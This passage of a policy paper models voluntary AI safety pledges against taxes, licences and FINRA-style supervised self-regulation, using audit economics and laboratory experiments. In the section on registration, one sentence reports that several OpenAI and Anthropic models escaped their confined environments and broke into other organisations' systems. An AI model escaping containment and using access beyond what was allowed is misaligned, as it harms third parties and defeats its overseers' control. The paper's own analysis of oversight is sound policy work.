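This result covers only pledges that form, so it doesn't show that charging companies for their own audits attracts more of them. When the fee prevents a pledge from forming, that pledge has no members, and a comparison of existing pledges leaves it out.

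Suppose ten industries, each like the one in the example, try to form a pledge. If the government pays for the audits, all ten succeed with five signatories each. If the signatories pay, and enforcement strength is 2 in five of the industries and 1.4 in the other five, the first five pledges form with nine signatories each and the others fail. Average membership among existing pledges rises from five to nine, but the average over all ten attempts falls from 5 to 4.5, counting each failure as zero. The average over all attempts would rise only if more than five-ninths of them succeeded.

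A similar mistake can happen within a single industry. If five firms have already signed a pledge with free checks and the government then makes them pay for the checks, four more firms won't necessarily join. The five would each lose 0.48 by continuing, so they would do better to abandon the pledge. It survives only if four outsiders realise this and agree which of them will join before it breaks up. The model leaves out this step because it assumes that firms know the fee when they first decide whether to sign.

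The harm from a failed pledge depends on the fallback. In the model, the tax follows at once and brings the industry down to the same target, so failure costs the firms money but doesn't make the public less safe. If the government hesitates, the industry may end up with neither a pledge nor a tax.

### What a designer has to estimate

To use these formulas, a designer needs to know how many firms there are, how much they value the risky activity, how much they would lose under the fallback and how likely the fallback is. For enforcement, the designer also needs to know the price of an audit, the largest fine the enforcer could collect and the share of breaches an audit would find. In the table below, one input changes at a time, starting from the pledge of nine with a fine of 1 and a fee of 0.167.

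| What the designer assumed | What turns out to be true | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An audit costs 0.5 | It costs 0.625 | Signatories cut 2.4 units instead of 3 |
| The enforcer can collect a fine of 1 per unit | It can collect 0.8 | Signatories cut 2.4 units instead of 3 |
| Audits find every breach | They miss one in five | Signatories cut 2.4 units instead of 3 |
| The first small amount of activity earns 1 per unit (b) | It earns 1.1 | Total activity is 8 units instead of 7 |
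| The tax is certain | It is 80 per cent likely | The pledge needs a tenth signatory |
| There are ten firms | An eleventh enters and stays outside | Each signatory would lose 0.321, and the pledge collapses |

The first three mistakes have the same effect because signatories respond only to the expected fine. If it is a fifth too low, each signatory makes a cut that is a fifth too small. The signatories can make up the shortfall by paying for more audits, but enforcement strength is now only 1.6, at which all ten firms have to sign. If the audits miss three breaches in ten, the strength falls to 1.4 and no pledge can form.

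Wrongful findings also weaken a pledge. In the treaty paper, McEvoy and Stranlund show that deterrence depends on the difference between the fine a cheat expects and the fine an honest member expects. If the chance of wrongly condemning an honest member and the chance of missing a cheat add up to one or more, no amount of auditing deters cheating. Below that point, errors raise both the fee and the number of members needed. The paper's membership formula leaves out the wrongful fines that honest members would expect to pay. Including them would raise the number further.

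For AI, accuracy may be the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a model of legal penalties and human oversight of AI, notes that no benchmark or certified procedure shows how likely it is that an AI error, once made, could be proved in court. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and tracking how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would reveal some mistakes, but two auditors can miss the same thing, particularly if both rely on AI tools. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, on one task, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

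The price of an audit is uncertain too. McEvoy and Stranlund assume that twice the money buys twice the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. They think the organisations doing this work, together with academics more widely, could probably audit the industry at the lower levels of assurance but could not immediately meet demand at the highest. A sudden increase in fees might therefore raise auditors' salaries before it produced many more audits. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. The relevant price is then the cost of monitoring a signatory for the whole period, which may be far more than the cost of one inspection.

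The last three rows of the table concern the industry and the government. If risky activity becomes 10 per cent more profitable at the start, firms want to do more of it and the old audit rate no longer deters them, so a third of the planned cut disappears. AI markets move fast enough that a change of that size could easily happen between two renewals of a pledge. A new entrant is worse, because the signatories have to offset all of its risky activity. Each signatory would lose 0.321, compared with 0.298 if the government raised the tax to keep eleven firms within the original target.

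Too much caution can also delay or prevent a pledge. If the enforcement strength is really 4, six signatories are enough. A designer who believes it is 2 and insists on at least nine might wait years for three companies the pledge didn't need, and one who believes it is 1.4 would never propose a pledge.

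## Choosing between a pledge, a tax and a licence

Firms sign a pledge when it costs them no more than the fallback. A government has to count costs differently, because much of what firms lose under a tax becomes public revenue and is not a cost to society. The costs to society are the profit that firms give up by restraining themselves and the money that anyone spends on audits. McEvoy and Stranlund compare the pledge with the tax by adding up these two costs.

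### What each option costs

The table shows the totals for the ten-firm example, with an enforcement strength of 2 whoever does the auditing.

| | Tax | Self-financed pledge, nine signatories | Government-audited pledge, five signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost through restraint | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Auditing | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| **Total cost to society** | **1.95** | **2.00** | **2.40** |
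| Loss to the ten firms together | 2.55 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Effect on the public purse | gains 0.60 | none | loses 1.50 |

In each case the industry cuts its risky activity from ten units to seven, so the public gets the same protection. The total profit lost differs because each further cut costs a firm more than the last, so it is cheapest to spread the three units evenly over all ten firms, as the tax does. A pledge with nine signatories costs them slightly more in total than the tax costs the ten firms, and a pledge with five costs twice as much.

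The firms would rank the options in the opposite order. They lose least under the pledge that the government audits, because taxpayers pay for the audits, but that option costs society the most. An industry that offers to restrain itself if the government pays for the audits may therefore be offering a bad deal for society.

McEvoy and Stranlund assume that collecting tax revenue only moves money around. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count revenue as one of the main reasons to tax AI, since it could pay for oversight that governments now struggle to fund. If the public valued each unit of revenue at 10 per cent above face value, the cost of the tax in the example would fall from 1.95 to 1.74, making it much harder for a pledge to compete with the tax.

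### Why fewer signatories do not mean a smaller audit bill

McEvoy and Stranlund show that a pledge is no cheaper to police than a tax if the two enforcers are equally strong. Some earlier writers had expected it to be cheaper because the enforcer of a pledge has to watch only the firms that signed.

Under the tax, each firm reports its activity and pays tax on what it reports. A firm that hides a unit saves 0.3 in tax. If the fine is 1 for each hidden unit, the government has to audit 30 per cent of firms, or three of the ten, to make hiding unprofitable. The pledge also needs three audits, whether it has nine signatories or five. It has fewer firms to check than the tax does, but each has cut further and has more to gain by cheating, and these two effects cancel out.

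The effects of group size and depth of cut on the cost of policing cancel exactly because, in the profit formula, the temptation to cheat grows in proportion to the cut. If it grew faster, a small group making deep cuts would cost more to police than the whole industry making shallow ones.

Whether a pledge or a tax costs less also depends on the kind of audit. In the model, an enforcer can spread inspections thinly over many firms, but some AI companies have offered something closer to a permanent presence. In a post reproduced in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Suppose that a resident team costs 0.15 per firm however tempted the firm is, and that policing the tax would take the same teams. The tax would still cost 1.95 in total, but a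 self-financed pledge would now need only seven signatories and seven teams, and would cost 1.69. The earlier writers would then be right, and the pledge would cost society less even though its enforcer was no better than the government's.

### How much stronger the pledge's enforcer must be

With ordinary inspections, a self-financed pledge that leaves some firms outside can cost less than the tax only if its enforcer is stronger than the government's, by enough that the saving on audits outweighs the loss from uneven restraint. In the example, this loss is 0.05 and the private enforcer's strength is 2. The pledge then costs less if the government's enforcement strength is below about 1.94, so the private enforcer needs an advantage of just over 3 per cent.

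In general, the private enforcer's strength must exceed the government's by a factor of more than

1 + αf·t(n − s)/(2b″s),

where αf is the private enforcer's strength and n − s is the number of outsiders. If every firm joins, the factor is 1 and any advantage will do. It grows with the number of outsiders.

| Private enforcer's strength | Signatories | Total cost of the pledge | Government strength at which the tax costs the same | Advantage needed |
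|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 2.45 | 1.50 | any |
| 2 | 9 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 19% |
| 5 | 6 | 1.35 | 3.33 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 150% |

A better private enforcer makes the pledge cheaper, but it also lowers the fee, so fewer firms have to join and those that do must cut further. At a strength of 10, the private enforcer would have to be two and a half times as strong as the government's before the pledge became the cheaper choice.

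This also makes the 3 per cent figure a little fragile. It depends on the government's strength being below 2. If the government's strength is exactly 2, eight signatories become enough once the private enforcer's strength reaches about 2.03, and the ninth firm leaves. The pledge then doesn't match the tax until the private enforcer reaches 2.16, an advantage of 8 per cent over the government. Nobody can measure the strength of an AI auditor that precisely. When nearly the whole industry would join, the two options cost about the same, so a government might reasonably decide on other grounds, such as how soon each could start or whether it needs the revenue.

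McEvoy and Stranlund set three conditions for a pledge to be more efficient than a tax. The signatories must pay for enforcement. Some number of them must be able to meet the target and be at least as well off as under the tax. The pledge's enforcer must also have significantly better monitoring than the government, or a heavier penalty.

They also prove that a pledge enforced by the government never costs less than the tax. The government uses the same auditors and fines for both, so audits cost the same, but the pledge still divides the restraint unevenly. A strong enough government can do better by auditing a pledge itself than by leaving that to the signatories' enforcer. In the example, its strength would have to exceed 2.73, compared with 2 for the private enforcer. But a government that strong could impose the tax at a total cost of 1.55, while either kind of pledge would cost about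 2.00.

Charging the signatories for the government's audits would not bring the pledge's cost below the tax's. At a strength of 2, the fee would raise membership to nine and lower the cost to 2.00, compared with 1.95 for the tax.

### If the fallback is a licence

McEvoy and Stranlund compare a pledge only with a tax. The arithmetic in this subsection applies their profit formula to a licence and does not come from their paper.

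Suppose a licence limits each of the ten firms to 0.7 units, the amount each would choose under the tax. Each firm would lose 0.045 in profit but pay no tax on those units. If the licence had no other cost, no firm would prefer a self-financed pledge, because even if all ten firms signed, each would lose the same 0.045 and also pay 0.15 for audits.

Licences usually cost more. A firm may have to pay fees, wait for a decision and risk refusal. For a pledge to form, these extra costs must be at least 0.15 per firm, or $15 million if a unit of profit is $100 million. At exactly 0.15, the pledge forms only if all ten firms join, but at higher costs it can form without some of them.

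| Extra cost of the licence to each firm | Total loss to each firm under the licence | Signatories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.145 | no pledge |
| 0.15 | 0.195 | 10 |
| 0.18 | 0.225 | 9 |
| 0.22 | 0.265 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 0.345 | 7 |

A developer that earns $100 million a year from the products concerned would lose $15 million if the licence delayed them by about eight weeks. A one-in-three chance of refusal would have the same effect without any fee or delay if a refused firm had to give up the risky activity altogether, because it would then lose a further 0.455. However, such a licence would also push the industry's activity well below the target.

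The licensing office must also pay for audits. A firm held to 0.7 units can gain 0.3 per unit by exceeding its limit, so an office with an enforcement strength of 2 would also spend 1.50 on audits. Recovering this from the firms would require a fee of 0.15 each. If the fee only covers the audits, firms are therefore indifferent between a licence and a full pledge, and even a short delay would make them prefer the pledge.

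The licence fee adds nothing to society's total cost, because it pays for audits already counted there, but delay and paperwork do add to it. If each firm paid the 0.15 fee and lost another 0.03 through delay, the licence would cost society 2.25, and the pledge of nine that it provoked would cost 2.00. The pledge would then be cheaper even though its enforcer was no stronger than the government's. A government could therefore make almost any pledge look good by threatening a sufficiently wasteful licence. Delay can also improve safety, if the office uses the eight weeks to find a dangerous fault, but the model can't account for this benefit.

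A tax and a licence also differ in ways that don't appear when all firms are identical. Suppose restraint costs five of the ten firms twice as much as the others. Under a uniform licence, each firm cuts 0.3 and together they lose 0.675 in profit. Under a tax of 0.4, the five high-cost firms would cut 0.2 each and the others 0.4, for a total loss of 0.60. But the government has to guess the right tax. If the first small amount of activity earns 1.1 per unit instead of the expected 1, taxed firms will carry out eight units instead of seven. A licence would hold them to seven if the office raised its audit rate from 30 to 40 per cent. Where one more unit could contribute to a catastrophe, a fixed limit may be worth the higher cost.

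### Who would be the stronger enforcer in AI

Enforcement strength is the number of audits that the money buys multiplied by the largest penalty. The case for a self-financed AI pledge therefore depends on the size of the penalties and the price of a useful audit, which is determined by access and expertise.

The state starts with poor access to AI models, and most of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies that build them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it, but can't do that with the most advanced AI models, whose methods and training data companies keep secret. Testers who use only a model's public interface may not see which filters are shaping its answers, or know whether the company has since changed the model.

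A private enforcer has no automatic right to that knowledge either. It sees only what the signatories agree to show it, and they could later change their minds. A state can compel disclosure and punish false answers if its legislature passes the necessary law. But companies would probably volunteer more to a private enforcer they had helped design. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, suggests that companies could lend the enforcer safety staff to help write the audit rules.

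The private side looks stronger on expertise. Faivre and Cen report that the US budget for 2026 gave up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves, has a budget of $1.3 billion, according to Thomas. That money comes from industry fees, and the budget is almost as large as that of the federal agency that supervises FINRA. A body with similar funding could pay market salaries, which government pay rules prevent agencies from doing.

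But a large budget doesn't by itself make an enforcer stronger in the model's sense. If a private body pays an auditor three times a civil servant's salary, the auditor has to be three times as productive to provide as much auditing for the same money. Higher pay may well be worth it when the cheaper auditor would miss the breach, but no one has measured this for AI. Industry money can also fund public regulators. Faivre and Cen mention that fees on tobacco companies help to pay for their regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration.

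The state has a clear advantage on penalties. FINRA can fine a broker, suspend it or bar it permanently, and Thomas explains that a bar ends the broker's business because the law lets only members trade securities. A signatory expelled from a voluntary AI pledge could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt it mainly if customers insisted on membership, and AI customers have not yet shown that they would.

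Some proposals would attach a legal benefit to membership of a voluntary body, which would make losing membership a heavier penalty. Thomas describes a Californian bill, SB-813, under which the state would license private verifiers, and companies that passed their checks could gain some protection from lawsuits. Losing that protection could hurt a developer far more than losing its place on a list of signatories. Thomas objects that joining would still be voluntary, so a company in a hurry could decline.

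On the evidence so far, a private enforcer might audit AI developers more skilfully than a government, but a government willing to use its powers could punish them much more severely. Because audit skill and severity of punishment multiply, McEvoy and Stranlund's third condition looks hard for a purely private AI pledge to meet. The condition is easier to meet if the government is unwilling to act, but such a government cannot credibly threaten a tax or a licence, so the pledge loses its fallback.

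### Proposals to tax AI

Faivre and Cen list several current American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers and infrastructure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that considers data centres' energy use. Virginia's legislators have approved a tax on data centres' electricity.

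None of these would work as the fallback in the ten-firm example, because a developer would owe the same shares, or the same tax on its electricity, whether it had tested all its products or none. Signing a safety pledge would save it money only if the government agreed to drop the tax in return, and the government would then lose revenue it wanted for other purposes.

A tax that discouraged unsafe development would need a rate and a measurable quantity to apply it to. Economists usually recommend setting the rate equal to the harm done by one more unit of the taxed activity. Faivre and Cen consider this especially difficult for catastrophic risk, since both the probability and the expected damage are speculative. They also call thresholds based on a model's size or training compute brittle, because firms can restructure to stay just below them. Electricity is easy to meter, but a careful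 developer may use as much of it as a careless one, so even a tax that the government enforced strongly would limit the wrong thing.

Another option is to reduce the tax for systems that do well on safety benchmarks. The tax would then match each system's risk more closely, but developers might train their systems to do well on the benchmarks without making them safer.

The case for a tax is largely practical. Tax offices already have auditors and records, and companies know how to file returns. In the United States, a tax can also pass the Senate by a simple majority, whereas most other laws effectively need 60 of its 100 votes, which could make a tax a more believable threat than a licence. However, tax auditors know how to check a company's accounts, while checking whether it ran its safety tests properly would take the same scarce specialists as any other AI audit.

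Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move their computing to another country, lobby for exemptions, or treat the tax as the price of carrying on. In the model, some firms can carry on and pay as long as the industry's total falls, but this matters a great deal when a single developer could cause the danger alone. Faivre and Cen conclude that taxes should complement other rules, not replace them.

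### Licensing and registration

Hadfield proposes registration, a lighter measure than a licence. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government before offering them in the country. They would disclose how much computing power and data they used, what safety tests they ran, and what they knew about each model's abilities and risks. The information would stay confidential, and developers would not have to pass any test. Hadfield, who first made the proposal with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, notes that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but has no such scheme for AI models.

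Enforcement would rely partly on customers. A business buying access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, as an employer checks that a new worker may legally work in the country, or face a penalty. This would spread the monitoring over thousands of buyers and reach foreign developers too. The government could also stop a model quickly by suspending its registration, which would cut off its commercial customers.

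Registration alone would be a poor fallback. It is meant to cost developers little, and in the ten-firm example a self-financed pledge can form only if the alternative costs each firm at least 0.15 beyond the restraint itself. Registration could do more for enforcement. Auditors could use the disclosures to decide where to look, and suspending a model is a heavier penalty than any private body can impose. If the government made that penalty available to a pledge's enforcer, the signatories could pay for fewer audits.

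Hadfield leaves open whether the scheme should cover models that a company uses only internally, and says that customers may need a technical way to check a registration each time they use a model. Leaving out internal models may be a serious gap, since Le360 reports that several OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their confined environments and broke into other organisations' websites and platforms. A rule that applies only when a developer starts selling a model could come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

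A full licence, with tests to pass before release, would address more of the risk but would require the government to define what counts as passing. Hadfield argues that the science for this doesn't yet exist. She and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government instead set the outcome, for instance that a model must not make biological weapons easier to build than existing tools do. The government would also license competing private regulators to design the tests, and each developer would choose which regulator tested it.

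Thomas replies that the government could not know whether the private regulators' tests worked without running tests of its own. If so, society would pay for two layers of auditing. In the example, a second layer costing only a thirtieth as much as the first would add 0.05 to the total cost, which equals the difference between the tax and the pledge with nine signatories.

### Supervised self-regulation on the FINRA model

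In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI similar to FINRA. According to Le360, companies would fund it, independent experts and developers of open models would sit on its board, and the most advanced developers would submit new models to it before selling them. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

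Thomas sets out the fullest version, in which Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join a self-regulatory body. This body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Members would fund the body and help write its rules. The agency would approve the rules and have the final say on punishments. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them. A company that released a model in breach of the rules could face a fine, a suspension or, in extreme cases, a ban from the business.

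This arrangement combines a private enforcer's expertise with the state's penalties. Because companies cannot decline to join, it is in effect a licence rather than a pledge, although the industry helps to write the conditions. All ten firms in the example would be members, so restraint would cost only 0.45, and the arrangement would be cheaper than the tax if the private enforcer had any advantage over the government's own. With an enforcement strength of 3, the total cost would be 1.45. Nobody would have to work out the smallest viable membership or rely on enough firms choosing to sign.

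These figures assume that the target stays the same, and the main objection is that members who write the rules could make it easier. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone, Le360 reports. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance, where he thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

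In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark Thomas accepts that industry capture of a supervised body is a real danger, but thinks companies already influence policy through private lobbying and would do so more openly in such a body. He also expects a dozen AI developers to be easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 brokers, among whom Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud. But a dozen members, each with a seat on the board and great political influence, could also be harder to discipline. Thomas says that many details of how to adapt and govern such a body are still unspecified.

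Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

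Le360 reports that even a body set up by the industry alone would need a law, partly to protect its members from accusations of forming a cartel. President Trump and several Republicans have repeatedly said they don't want to constrain the industry, officially because they fear that China would overtake it. In August, the government did introduce a voluntary process for evaluating new models.

Without a law, the new authority would be much closer to a self-financed pledge than to FINRA. It could charge fees and publish standards, but it could not make a reluctant developer join or stop an expelled one from selling its models. It would also be forming while the government said it did not want to impose a fallback, and in the basic model, no developer signs under those conditions. The three companies must have some other reason to go ahead, such as fear of an accident that would hurt them all,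 or the hope of shaping a later law.

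## Testing the prediction: laboratory groups and the assumptions that may fail

The most direct test of self-financed auditing used laboratory groups that, like the companies behind the planned Standards Authority, faced no threat of a tax or licensing requirement that they could avert. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (2008), McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues asked students to decide whether to join an agreement that would benefit signatories and outsiders alike. Two members of the team, McEvoy and Stranlund, were testing their own theory.

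### An agreement among ten players

In each round, each of ten players could produce one unit of an unnamed product. A unit cost its producer 7 experimental dollars (worth 10 US cents each) and paid 3 to everyone in the group, including the producer. A lone producer would therefore lose 4, while the group would gain 23. The unit is like one developer's safeguards, which benefit everybody but cost the developer more than it gets back.

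Players first chose whether to join an agreement to produce, and their screens showed how many others had joined or refused as they decided. They couldn't talk, and the computer regrouped them after every round. If too few joined, nobody produced and each player earned 8.

In the version with free checks, signatories could not cheat. With s signatories, each earned 8 + 3s − 7, so three were enough to make each better off than without an agreement. In the version with self-financed auditing, joining cost a further 8.08, which raised the smallest viable membership to six. Players saw this fee only as lower figures in their table of earnings. Signatories could now cheat, but each had an 80 per cent chance of being audited, and the enforcer fined those caught cheating 6. Cheating saved 4 but brought an expected fine of 4.8, so on average it reduced a signatory's earnings.

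Two more versions help explain the results. In one, production cost 15.08, as much as production and audits together, but signatories couldn't cheat. The other kept the audits and required all ten players to join.

| Version | Signatories required | Agreements that formed | Average signatories when formed | Signatories who complied | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free checks | 3 | 96% | 4.3 | all | 4.1 |
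| Self-financed audits | 6 | 54% | 6.7 | 68% | 2.5 |
| Free checks, higher production cost | 6 | 62% | 6.2 | all | 3.8 |
| Self-financed audits, everyone must join | 10 | 88% | 10 | 71% | 6.3 |

Each version involved 40 students and produced 52 group outcomes. In theory, every group should have reached an agreement with exactly the required number of signatories, and nobody should have cheated.

### More signatories but fewer agreements

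When self-financed agreements formed, they had 6.7 signatories on average, compared with 4.3 when checks were free. The theory predicts such an increase, but the result supports it only weakly, because the experimenters did not allow self-financed agreements with fewer than six signatories.

Nearly half of the groups failed to reach six signatories. If those groups are counted as having no members, average membership fell from 4.1 to 3.6. About a third of signatories then cheated, so average production fell from 4.1 units to 2.5. The theory had predicted that production would rise from three units to six, since each extra signatory in this game produces an extra unit.

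Groups produced 2.5 units, not the predicted six. McEvoy and colleagues attribute 62 per cent of the gap to the higher cost of joining and the larger number of signatories required, and the other 38 per cent to cheating. When joining cost just as much but nobody could cheat, groups still produced only 3.8 units, because many of them never reached an agreement.

The cheating is harder to explain. A signatory who cheated had a one-in-five chance of ending up 4 better off than by complying and a four-in-five chance of ending up 2 worse off, so complying was worth 8 US cents more on average. Perhaps students will gamble over 8 cents when a company facing a $30 million fine would not. But in McEvoy and Stranlund's theory, the enforcer buys only enough audits to make cheating unprofitable. In the laboratory, the expected fine was 20 per cent higher than it needed to be for that, and some signatories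 still cheated.

More audits would have made the agreement less attractive. At the same price per audit, checking every signatory would have raised the fee from 8.08 to 10.10. Six honest signatories would then have earned 8.90 each, only slightly more than the 8 they could have earned without an agreement. Even at the actual fee, signatories gained nothing on average. Those who complied earned 7.67 and those who cheated could expect 7.86, while outsiders earned 21.06.

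The 52 results are not independent, because the same 40 students kept meeting each other in new groups. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than they look, but a fall from 96 to 54 per cent is still large. Unlike the students, AI companies can negotiate, which might help them reach agreement. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2011) published the study in a journal under the same title, with the same conclusions.

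### Why requiring everyone worked better

Although any one player could block an agreement that required all ten, such agreements formed more often than those that required only six. When six were enough, a player who stayed out of a successful agreement could earn 26, while an honest signatory earned 11, so everyone had a reason to wait for others to sign. When all ten had to join, nobody could free ride by staying out, and each could earn 23.

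McEvoy and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, and add that some players may have refused to sign so that others could not free-ride. They conclude that agreements may need higher membership requirements, perhaps full membership, and stricter enforcement than the theory suggests.

In theory, an agreement of ten isn't stable in this game. If one player left, the other nine could continue and earn about 20 each, much more than 8, so they would want to waive the requirement. The player who left would earn 35. The computer enforced the requirement in the laboratory, but AI developers facing one holdout would have to enforce it themselves, against their own short-term interest.

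### Players who refuse to carry a free rider

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players in groups of four form an organisation and decide for themselves how many members were enough. Each player received 20 points a round and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each point in the pot paid every player 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other. Members of the organisation had to contribute all their points and share a running cost of 2. Those willing to join learned how many others were willing, and then had to agree unanimously to go ahead.

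At a return of 0.4, three members would earn about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. Three was therefore the smallest viable membership, and the theory predicts that three players would form the organisation while the fourth stayed outside and earned 44. But when exactly three players were willing to join, they formed the organisation only 23 per cent of the time. When all four were willing, they formed it 69 per cent of the time overall and 94 per cent of the time in the last five of the 20 rounds.

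At a return of 0.65, two members were enough to make an organisation viable. Pairs and groups of three each went ahead with one a little under 40 per cent of the time, and groups of four did so 91 per cent of the time. In both versions, players hardly ever formed an organisation with too few members to be viable, so the calculation gave a good lower limit on membership. It predicted the actual number of members poorly, because 83 per cent of the organisations in the first version and 68 per cent in the second included every player.

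Kosfeld and colleagues explain this by fairness. With three members at a return of 0.4, going ahead would earn each member an extra 3.3 points but leave the outsider 20.7 points ahead. A member willing to give up a sixth of a point to avoid each point of that gap would refuse. Refusing could also be a bargaining tactic. The same four people played together for all 20 rounds, so a free rider who gained nothing in one round might join in the next. AI developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so either motive could apply to them.

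Being able to form an organisation more than doubled average contributions at the lower return, from 5.0 points to 10.6. At the higher return, the increase was small and could have been due to chance. But when groups at the higher return failed to form an organisation, their members contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. The evidence for this difference is marginal, but if it is real, a failed attempt at a pledge could reduce the restraint companies would otherwise have shown.

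Members of these organisations couldn't cheat. In an extra version of the experiment they could, but the organisation punished them for it. This slowed learning but made no other significant difference. The cheating that McEvoy and colleagues found may therefore depend on how certain the punishment is.

Other experiments also find that groups often fail to set up arrangements that would help them. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey by Dannenberg and Gallier, reports that people tend to cooperate more under rules they have chosen than under rules imposed on them. However, many players fail to adopt such rules and often do badly as a result, so the survey doesn't conclude that free choice is better. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, finds that few players joined a coalition that required members to do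 whatever was best for the coalition as a whole.

These results cast doubt on the predicted pledge of nine in the ten-firm example. The nine would each lose 0.222 while the tenth lost nothing, and the nine might prefer the tax to that. A designer should probably aim for all ten and expect a pledge to fail more often than the formula implies.

### Firms of different sizes

The players in these experiments were identical, as are the firms in the model. The ten-firm example can show what happens when firms differ. The arithmetic here and in the next two subsections extends McEvoy and Stranlund's formulas and does not come from their papers.

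Suppose that one leading firm carries out 5.5 of the industry's ten units of risky activity and nine small firms carry out half a unit each. The leader is eleven times as large as a small firm, so it can cut eleven times as much at eleven times the cost, and the tax would also cost it eleven times as much. The signatories' share of the industry's activity now matters, rather than their number.

With free checks, the signatories need 42 per cent of the activity. The leader could meet this target alone, as could the nine small firms together, with 45 per cent, and each side would prefer that the other did. If the signatories pay for their own audits, enforcement strength is 2 and the cost of auditing a firm grows with its size, they need 81 per cent. The leader and six small firms would then sign, making seven signatories instead of nine. The leader can't free ride in this case because the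 small firms can't meet the target without it.

If auditing the leader cost no more than auditing a small firm, the leader could meet the target alone and pay for its own audits, losing 1.09 compared with 1.40 under the tax. Concentration therefore tends to make a pledge easier to form and to reduce the number of signatories. It also gives the largest firm a veto whenever the others can't meet the target without it.

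Differences in willingness have the opposite effect. Suppose the ten firms are the same size, but two won't sign any pledge because they are sure that the government will never impose the tax. A pledge with free checks needs five signatories and can still find them among the other eight, but a self-financed pledge needs nine and cannot form. The more firms a pledge needs, the more likely it is that one of them will be unwilling to sign.

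### When one careless firm is enough

Signatories can't make up for a careless outsider if the danger depends on the least careful firm, as it might if any one developer could release a catastrophic model. Nine careful firms and one careless one would then be about as dangerous as ten careless ones.

A government that understood this would drop the tax only if all ten firms cut their activity to 0.7 units. If any firm stayed out, all ten would be taxed, so no firm could gain by staying out. All ten would sign, at a loss of 0.045 each with free checks or 0.195 each with self-financed audits. The audit fee would no longer bring in extra members, because all ten would join without it. It could only make the pledge less worthwhile or, at an enforcement strength below 1.43, impossible.

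The closest evidence comes from the laboratory agreements that required all ten players to join. Of these, 88 per cent formed, but only 71 per cent of their signatories complied. If each signatory had complied independently at that rate, all ten would have complied in about 3 per cent of the agreements. A pledge against this kind of danger needs much stronger enforcement than one against a danger that adds up across firms, where a few breaches do limited harm.

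### When outsiders win customers

Competition for customers adds to the cost of signing. If each outsider takes business worth 0.04 from each signatory, the pledge needs seven signatories instead of five when checks are free, and all ten when signatories pay for their own audits at a strength of 2. In the second case, nine signatories would not be enough because each would lose 0.262, slightly more than the 0.255 they would lose under the tax.

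Competition also makes cheating more tempting, because a signatory that secretly skips its tests can win customers from those that run theirs. If each unit of cheating brought in business worth more than 0.12, the enforcer would need more audits than even ten signatories could pay for. Competition therefore raises the number of signatories a self-financed pledge needs, and that number soon exceeds the number of firms available.

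Han and colleagues model the competition as a race between two teams. In each round, a careful team pays for safety precautions and advances one step, while a careless team pays nothing and, in their main example, advances one and a half steps. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which the teams share if they tie. But a careless winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

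If both teams are careless, they finish one and a half times as fast. When the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent, they gain more from the extra speed than they lose from the danger. Above about 78 per cent, a team does better by being careful, even if it thinks its rival is as likely to be careless as careful. Between these levels, both teams would do better if both were careful, but competition pushes them towards carelessness.

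Teams in the model can promise each other to be careful, and the promise binds them only if both make it. If a team breaks the promise, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Teams that never promised are free to be careless. In simulations where teams copy whichever strategies have done well, such promises reduced carelessness in the middle range more than punishment alone did. When punishment was weak, some teams made the promise and broke it.

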